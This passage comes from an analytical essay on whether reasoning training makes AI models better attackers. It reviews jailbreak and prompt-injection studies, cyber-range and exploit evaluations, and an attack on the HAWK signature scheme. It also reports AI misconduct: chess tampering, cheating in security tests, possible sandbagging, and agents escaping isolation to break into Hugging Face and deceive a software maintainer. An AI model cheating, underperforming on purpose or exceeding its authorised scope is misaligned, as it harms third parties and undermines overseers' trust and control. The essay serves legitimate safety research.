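None of the attackers in the experiment came from a family trained as reasoning models, so the curve describes what happened as general ability rose through larger models, more data and ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning training may raise a benchmark score in a different way, and the same increase in score may not bring the same increase in attack success.

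Later results suggest that the trend goes in the same direction for reasoning models. In Kurakin and colleagues' prompt injection experiments, where every attacker used reasoning, the stronger attacker succeeded more often against the same targets. Those results don't show whether the slope of 1.73 still applies.

A more specific reason for doubt is that Panfilov and colleagues found that a model's social-science scores predicted its success as an attacker better than its science and mathematics scores did. They conclude that developers should measure and control how well their models persuade and manipulate. An attacker that knows more psychology may better predict what another model will accept, since both learned from human text.

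This is a correlation across models, and models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so it doesn't show that teaching a model psychology would make it a better attacker. Answering questions about persuasion is also different from persuading. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 failed to find out what a target knew, even though it could answer hard questions.

The correlation still matters for transfer, because reasoning training concentrates on the subjects that predicted attack success less well. Hu and colleagues found that mathematics training lowered a small model's scores on questions in fields such as law and medicine. Suppose such training raises an attacker's overall score from 0.62 to 0.70, entirely through better mathematics. Against a target at 0.62, the curve would predict a rise in attack success from 69% to 80%. If attacks depend more on what the social-science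 questions measure, the real rise would be smaller, possibly zero.

This doubt applies to attacks made through conversation. Social-science knowledge is unlikely to be the best predictor of skill at finding flaws in software.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning can also help the target. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model its written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. A model trained this way can apply a rule to a request even if nothing like that request appeared in the training examples.

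In early 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more thinking time alone makes a model harder to attack. They reported that o1-preview and o1-mini became more robust to many kinds of attack as the models used more computation per question. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) summarises the exceptions. The benefit could disappear if an attacker made the model reason less, diverted its reasoning or exploited an ambiguous rule.

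*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a budget of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. Their software cut off the reasoning and asked for an answer when the budget ran out, or prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. The table gives approximate results for two of the models.

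| Type of attack | Model | Resisted with 100 tokens | Resisted with 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Extracting a secret from the model's instructions | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Direct harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |

Extra reasoning helped most where the model had a clear rule to apply. In the prompt injection test, the instructions told the model to ignore any other instructions in the supplied data, and a model with more room to reason was more likely to recognise and follow that rule. Harmful requests are often more ambiguous, and longer reasoning doesn't settle what the rule should be. Extra reasoning may therefore do little against jailbreaks, the kind of attack Panfilov and colleagues based their curve on.

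The attacks in these tests came from existing data sets and did not adapt to the target. Like the chess and *SIRAJ* experiments, these tests varied only how long a model reasoned, not whether it was trained to reason.

The effect reversed when the researchers assumed that an attacker could read the reasoning. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the malicious content, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, a 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 resisted about 90% of prompt injections with 100 tokens of reasoning, but less than 20% with 16,000. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 20–40%.

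Wu and colleagues explain that each extra token, like each extra attempt in an attack, is another chance to reveal something harmful. If that chance is one in 10,000 per token, it adds up to about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A secret password is compromised as soon as it appears in visible reasoning. But an attacker who uses a prompt injection usually wants the model to act on the instruction, and a model may mention an instruction in its reasoning only to reject it. The fall from 90% to below 20% therefore overstates the practical danger of injections.

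Many companies hide their models' reasoning, but this does not remove the problem entirely. Some models call tools while they reason, so a mistake can have consequences before the final answer. Attackers may also get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

Thinking time seems to protect models best when combined with safety training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that process both images and text, with different amounts of adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). Models that were already robust gained more robustness from extra computation. The paper proposes that the benefit depends on how closely the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, reasoning would widen the gap between well-defended and poorly defended models.

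### Computing after the attack arrives

Gluch and colleagues prove that a defender who computes after seeing an attack can be stronger than any defender who fixes a model in advance. The proof uses an artificial task based on a long calculation whose steps must happen in order:

- Each question has a level, which records how far the calculation has gone. A valid answer continues it by about the square root of the level, and can serve as the next question.
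- Half of the questions are encrypted, so the model cannot tell how hard they are.
- An attacker encrypts questions with its own key, decrypts the model's answers to check them, and feeds correct answers back as harder questions.

If the developer's training budget is *S* steps, the attacker needs on the order of √*S* rounds to reach questions beyond what the developer could have worked out in training. A fixed model with limited computation per answer must then fail. An active defender can carry out the roughly √*S* missing steps for the question it receives. With a training budget of a trillion steps, the defender would need on the order of a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

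The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions. The active defender also runs a separate calculation instead of using the trained model, so it is quite unlike a language model that thinks for longer. The theorem shows that extra computation can protect a system in principle, but experiments such as Wu and colleagues' are needed to measure how much it helps in practice.

Gluch and colleagues also show that extra computation does not always favour the same side. For a classification task that is not too hard to learn, there is either an attack with computing budget *S* that undetectably fools every defender with a budget well below √*S*, or a defence with budget *S* that withstands or detects every attacker with a budget well below √*S*, or both. Which of these exists depends on the task, so a defender is not guaranteed to be safe even with a much larger computing budget than its attackers.

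Experiments on scale have given mixed results too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* notes that larger models and more data made image classifiers more robust, while game-playing systems with superhuman skill remained vulnerable. An early study of language models found that larger ones resisted human testers better, but it compared only three sizes. Panfilov and colleagues cite *Scaling Trends* for the conclusion that attackers' gains from extra computation outpace defenders'. Their own curve concerns general ability rather than computation, so both findings can be true. A more capable target may resist a given attacker better, while attackers still gain faster than defenders when both use more computation.

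### When reasoning is the weakness

Some attacks do more harm as the target reasons more. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) studied prompt injections that make a model reason for far longer than its task requires. The attacker changes outside content that the model reads, such as a web page or a code repository. The model still gives the user a correct answer, so the user may notice nothing, but whoever runs the service pays for the extra tokens.

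The attack increased reasoning by up to 46 times on a set of reading-comprehension questions and up to 17 times in coding agents. Kumar and colleagues quote a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so every additional 10,000 tokens costs $2.70. An agent that repeats its work over many steps could become slow or too expensive to run. The defences the researchers tested were mostly ineffective or made the model worse at its task.

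Reasoning-token use rose by up to 2.3 times in newer models, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models are more vulnerable. Each successful attack also costs the victim more because they have higher prices per token. This is a clear exception to the idea that a more capable target is harder to attack, because the attacker exploits the target's tendency to work through hard problems.

The attacker also doesn't have to outwit the target, because the changed outside content only has to trigger behaviour that reasoning training rewards. The capability gap between the two may therefore be a poor predictor of whether an attack succeeds. Training a model to reason can create a weakness as well as a defence, although the computation wasted by this attack does much less harm than a leaked password or help with a weapon.

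### Differences between developers

Models released at about the same time can differ widely in how well they resist attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared four flagship models in the week of July 13, 2026. It covers requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

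The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from published work and online communities, and combined them into attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and put together another 500 with help from experts. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas. The costs are estimates for finding one such jailbreak by random search.

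| Target | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Differences in general ability are unlikely to explain these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than dedicated planning programs, yet hundreds of the expert-guided attacks worked on it. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including filters on a model's input, reasoning and output. They note that some developers already use such methods in their products. A developer's investment in these safeguards can therefore matter more than how capable its model is.

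Newer models from the same developer were not always safer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous versions from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks in these tests. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four areas it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already found, but more effectively, since combinations of model and area ranked almost identically under both methods (a correlation of 0.93). Expert guidance made a large difference against the weaker targets but produced no universal jailbreaks against the two stronger ones.

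A score of zero is still weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The researchers also left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target, and an attacker's ability to plan should matter most in those methods. Jain and colleagues' attackers almost never succeeded on the first attempt and needed to see the target's replies in order to improve, so a model that resists every fixed attack on the leaderboard could still fail against an attacker that learns from its refusals.

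## Attacks on software, networks and ciphers

Persuasion matters much less when the target is a computer system, so here premise 3 depends mainly on planning and technical knowledge. In 2026, the best models learned to take over a small simulated company network without help and to find unknown flaws in widely used software. But most of these targets did not react to the attack, and developers have published too little about how they trained these models to show how much of the skill comes from learning to reason.

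### Single tasks and a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to attack computer systems partly through narrow tasks, each covering a specific skill, such as finding flaws in a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates for the hardest of the four levels: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. These percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded on only three more attempts out of 105 than Mythos Preview. The gain over earlier models is much clearer, since no model could complete tasks at this level before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber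 capabilities*.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step route from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

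Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 finishes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In 3 of 10 attempts, that checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

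By July, Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download, also had this ability. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the 32-step range in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. Four closed models had finished the range by then, the two most reliable in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from carrying out the attacks, whereas the evaluators had to switch off safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability.

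### What a long chain of steps tests

In a chain of dependent steps, each step needs something obtained in an earlier one, such as access to another machine. The attacker has to remember what it has, decide what to try next and abandon approaches that don't work. It also has to be very reliable. If each of the 32 steps independently succeeds with the same probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is *p*^32, which is only 3.4% when *p* is 90%. The table shows the values of *p* implied by the measured results.

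| Model | Attempts that finished | Success rate per step that would give this result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 95.1% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |

Increasing the success rate at each step by about five percentage points is enough to raise the completion rate from one in ten to six in ten. A model could therefore do much better on the range by becoming slightly more skilled at each step, without planning any better.

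The steps of an attack are not equally hard. If they were, a model that finished one attempt in ten would get through about 12 steps on average, but Kimi K3 reached step 17. Its failures probably cluster at a few difficult steps later in the chain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar pattern for GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, which kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the technical skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Evaluators could test this by telling a stalled model what to achieve next, but not how. If the model then continued, it had probably stalled because it couldn't sustain the plan.

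The range also has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. It can keep trying things until one works, so persistence can partly replace planning. The range is more like a planning puzzle with some hidden information than a poker opponent, because nothing on the network adjusts to what the model does. Finishing it is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out a long plan, but weak evidence that it can plan against an adversary.

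### Newer models and stronger defences

The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on most tests but not on evasion, which in security usually means getting past defences without being detected or blocked.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
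| Attacks on real software and hardware, challenges solved (of 226) | 34 | 86 |
| Evasion tasks, average success | 51% | 52% |

The long scenarios, from the CyScenarioBench benchmark, test planning more directly than the narrow tasks do because they require a model to adapt and recover from failed steps. Evasion is the part of an attack most like playing against an opponent. The flat evasion score is a rough measure, because the evasion tasks belong to a set of only 22 that also covers two other skills. Still, it suggests that models can get much better at long attacks without getting better at avoiding defences.

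Skill at planning puzzles does not guarantee success in these scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the best dedicated planner in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, but it scored zero on CyScenarioBench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The model may have lacked security knowledge, but refusals or an unsuitable harness could also have caused the zero.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. OpenAI's own tests, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), had a different result. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to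 the official release. It also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The two sets of tests used different targets and probably different amounts of computing, so both results can be right. The protections in a browser or operating system are much harder to get past than an undefended network, but they are fixed when the attack begins, and no one investigates an alert or changes a password halfway through. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, which should show how well models plan when a defender responds.

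### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attack on software usually involves finding a flaw and building an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do something unauthorised. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on both in June 2026.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index for exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits.

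The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to help selected organisations search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

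Differences in planning could explain this contrast. Many copies of a model can search different parts of a program at once, so a weaker planner with a large budget can still find many flaws, but building an exploit often involves steps that depend on one another. The contrast may also come from the tests. Epoch found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was hard enough to separate the best models, so Mythos Preview could have improved more at finding flaws than anyone measured. Models have improved since then, and Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had missed.

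### A mathematical attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a model had found a weakness in the design, rather than the code, of HAWK, a system for producing digital signatures. Computers use these signatures to check that a message or website is authentic. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team including Léo Ducas developed HAWK to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. HAWK was then a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but nobody was using it to protect real systems.

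Mythos Preview and one Anthropic researcher found an attack that cuts HAWK's effective key length roughly in half. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the company's usage prices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's advantage over other schemes.

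Several copies of the model worked together, reading published research, developing mathematical arguments and running experiments. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure would make an attack possible, but had not settled whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. One copy rejected the key idea too early, and another worked out how to use it. The human researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on project management.

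The attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, attributes it to applying known tools much more thoroughly than people had. It also notes that the result is easy to check, because the code recovers keys for a weakened version of HAWK within hours.

The HAWK result strongly supports premise 3 for targets that are mathematical designs. Breaking HAWK was a mathematics problem whose answer a program could check, the same kind of problem that reasoning training uses. Anthropic connects the result to its models' success in research mathematics. The result is little help in judging attacks on defended networks, because HAWK does not respond to an attack and the attacker does not have to predict what anyone will do. Anthropic also did not report trying the same search with a version of the model from before its reasoning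 training.

### Is the skill a by-product?

If general training also produces attack skill, a developer could create a capable attacker without intending to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees attack skills increasingly emerging from general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming. A blog post, *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview's skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

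That statement is narrower than some accounts of it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. The quoted wording does not rule out training on published security research, or on fixing bugs that happen to be security flaws, because a developer can do either without setting out to teach exploitation.

Trends over time fit the by-product view. AISI estimates how long a cyber task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. Using data from the research organisation METR, it estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. If the same improvements drive both, the rates should be similar. These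 trends don't show that reasoning training is responsible, because developers were also improving their models' coding and tool use over the same period.

OpenAI's account makes a pure by-product explanation less likely for some models. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (February 2026) described the model as the company's first "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The model scored 77.6% on a set of security challenges, compared with 67.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The predecessor's score supports the by-product view, because it was achieved without such direct training. The 10-point increase could come from the security training, but the new model also improved by 13 points on a general test of command-line use, a skill that security challenges often need.

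GPT-5.5 came after GPT-5.3-Codex, so its 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks may also partly reflect security training. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's reinforcement learning only in general terms and doesn't list the tasks.

Kimi K3 may further complicate the by-product view. On a benchmark of 41 known browser flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from a stronger model may explain the gap. If so, a model can pick up much of another's general ability without its most advanced attack skills. This explanation is speculative, and Kimi K3 may simply be weaker overall.

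### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Better harnesses, rather than better models, could explain some of the progress. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, tested this at Anthropic by running several models in the same harness on the same 41 browser flaws. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on the target for 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so for any. Only one other model on the benchmark's leaderboard succeeded, for two flaws, and it used a private harness. A harness can therefore help, but it does not explain Mythos Preview's lead.

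Prompting can matter as much as software. In a second cryptography project, Anthropic would have underestimated Mythos Preview without a researcher's prompting. The model at first would not search seriously for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, because it treated the task as impossible. After the researcher pushed it to look for new ideas, it made progress and eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

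More computing per attempt also helps. On the 32-step range, models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit. But newer models do better on AISI's narrow tasks even when every model has the same 2.5 million tokens, so larger budgets cannot fully explain the improvement. AISI also found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. If reasoning training allows a model to use a long attempt well, then some of the gain from more computing is also an effect of that training.

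Security data in training is the hardest explanation to exclude. Astra scored 100% on the browser benchmark, and OpenAI suspects that it had seen some of the flaws before. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than Sol, so memory of particular flaws cannot explain the whole gain. Practice on other security problems could still explain it, because a general skill at exploiting flaws would carry over to new ones. A model can also cheat in security tests, which the next section covers.

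The cleanest comparison would start from one pre-trained model. A developer would train one copy on mathematics and ordinary programming, and another on the same tasks plus security problems, then test both copies and the original on recently disclosed flaws with the same harness and token limit. The first copy's gain over the original would measure how much the non-security training improves attack skill, and the second copy's further gain would measure the effect of the security training. Rerunning the original with a better harness, and then with more tokens, would show how much each contributes without further training. The pre-training text might contain security material, but all the copies would share it.

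AISI's results for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are a small step in this direction. The older checkpoint completed three of its ten attempts and the newer one six. Chance could explain that difference, but the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI does not say what training the model received between the two checkpoints, so the results don't show whether it had practised reasoning, programming or attacks.

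## Whether a model that can plan attacks will do so

Premise 4 of the argument for transfer requires that a model's refusals to attack do not cancel its gains in ability. Refusals matter when a user tells a model to attack, but a model may also attack unprompted because an attack is the easiest way to reach some other goal. Later training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Safety training and clear instructions prevent many attacks, but not reliably, and they offer little protection once anyone can retrain the model.

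### Models told to attack

Some models decline to take part, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in every game of MakeMeSay. Others stop early, as DeepSeek-R1 often did after obtaining one harmful answer.

Automated attackers usually try an attack, diagnose why it failed, write a better one and repeat. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested how well a target could diagnose failed attacks and write better ones itself. The main targets were AI agents running on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated business software. A program checked whether each agent had carried out the harmful action. After a failed attack, either the target's own session or a separate session of the same model diagnosed the problem, and one of the two then wrote the next attack.

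| Diagnosed the failure | Wrote the next attack | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% |

The target gave the more useful diagnoses, probably because its session still contained its instructions, the tool results and its reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often. A target's reasoning can therefore help an attacker understand the target as premise 3 requires.

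The target was much worse at writing the next attack, with a drop from 63.2% to 46.2%. It had produced the diagnosis itself, so a failure to understand what went wrong doesn't explain the drop. Refusals explain part of it, since the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. But in one harness GPT-5.1 refused in only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate on direct harmful requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but don't claim to know the cause. The separate session also had a context designed for writing attacks, which could explain some of the difference without refusals or sandbagging.

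In another harness, GPT-5.1's refusals rose from almost none to 84.0% of tasks when the target's session had to write the attacks. The same model was far more willing to write them in a separate session, so its refusals depended heavily on the setting. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, the success rate fell by only 2.4 to 10.6 points when the target wrote its own attacks.

Refusals also did not always stop an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 71–80% of tasks in every arrangement, yet attacks succeeded in about 43% of tasks when a separate session wrote them. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some attacks must have succeeded in tasks where the model refused at some point.

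### Cheating at chess

A model may attack without being told to if an attack is a shortcut to its goal. If the attack satisfies the literal terms of a task in a way the model's developers did not intend, researchers call it specification gaming.

In a well-known 2025 study by Palisade Research, models played chess against a stronger opponent. Unlike the chess tests described earlier, this one let the models tamper with the game's software. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in 88% of runs, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the experimenters explicitly nudged them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 among the other reasoning models that interfered with the game.

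The chess results suggest that reasoning models are more inclined than other models to attack the system around a task when they can't complete the task itself. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so these results alone can't show that reasoning training caused the difference in behavior.

### Cheating before and after reasoning training

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) made a closer comparison by testing four reasoning models, all open, against earlier versions of the same models in eight settings where they could cheat. In one setting, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. The model could report the problem or invent a summary that would pass an automatic check.

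The reasoning model cheated more often in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. A model that had cheated 10% of the time would cheat 13.2% of the time after the smallest increase and 27% after the largest. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Coding is common in reasoning training, so the models may have learned similar exploits during that training. Harmless practice at reasoning may also have made them more likely to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

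Some of the increase reflects greater ability rather than greater willingness to cheat, because the earlier versions often made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to have the chance. Reasoning for longer had a weaker effect than reasoning training. In a separate test, all six models cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models cheated at least as often with no written reasoning as at any other setting.

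Thaman found a larger gap on tasks that the models could have completed honestly. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a flaw in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both were built from the same pre-trained model, but V3 also had fine-tuning that R1-Zero did not get. Some of the gap could come from that fine-tuning discouraging exploits rather than from R1-Zero's reasoning training encouraging them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, also a reasoning model, did not cheat on the standard tasks, so learning to reason does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. However, Thaman reports that models with cheating rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. Better-protected test environments cut cheating rates by 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

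### Cheating in security tests

Security tests show whether models with permission to attack one system will stay within the limits of that permission. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. A run counted as cheating if the model went beyond the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. All five models cheated at least some of the time, without being prompted to.

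The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are lower limits, because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some attempts. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of training, including safety training, have a large influence. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

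Kouremetis and colleagues tested how much instructions help. They gave each of 22 models 23 security challenges, under three sets of instructions. The last two columns show the number of tasks in which models looked for published answers and the number in which they probed the test system itself. A model could do both in one task.

| Instructions | Tasks with a cheating attempt | Tasks solved honestly | Searched for answers online | Probed the test system |
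|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 26.1% | 161 | 15 |
| Told not to cheat | 18.6% | 36.0% | 76 | 29 |
| Warned that cheating meant failure | 8.5% | 34.4% | 25 | 20 |

The first row overstates misconduct, because the models had a web search tool and no rule against looking up answers, and looking up answers is not an attack. Probing the test system is closer to an attack, and the strict warning did not make it less common. Still, the warning sharply reduced cheating overall, and models solved more challenges honestly with the warning than without it. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of tasks without the warning and on none with it.

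Reasoning training does not predict these rates well. The only model that never cheated was a version of DeepSeek-R1, but it solved at most one of the 23 challenges under any instructions, so it may have lacked the skill to cheat.

Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measure of what Sol can do.

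### Attacks on outside systems

In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal security tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were largely looking for answers to their test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the attack. The test required the models to exploit software, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

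Impossible or nearly impossible tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. Training may also have strengthened the tendency. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, which had rewarded it.

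Some agents declined to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Another hesitated over harming real systems, then went ahead after a different agent told it to. The models were running with reduced safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. A model can therefore behave very differently in a stripped-down test than in a finished product, though the later test does not show that product safeguards would always work.

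AISI had a similar incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to persuade a maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

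The rate of nine runs in 43 is a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would normally behave. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had also misconfigured some runs, which led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. The runs were not fully independent either, because later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left. But some agents acted this way even when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents understood that the people and systems were real.

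In both incidents, models carried out long attacks that nobody had asked for. A developer who measures only whether a model refuses harmful requests would miss this risk, because every request in these tests was legitimate.

### How learning to cheat can spread

Reasoning training may make a model more willing to attack if the checker that scores its answers has flaws. In late 2025, Anthropic studied models that had learned to exploit flawed coding tasks during reinforcement learning. The models went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, according to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that training on examples of low-stakes cheating has led models to cheat in new settings and sometimes to misbehave in other ways.

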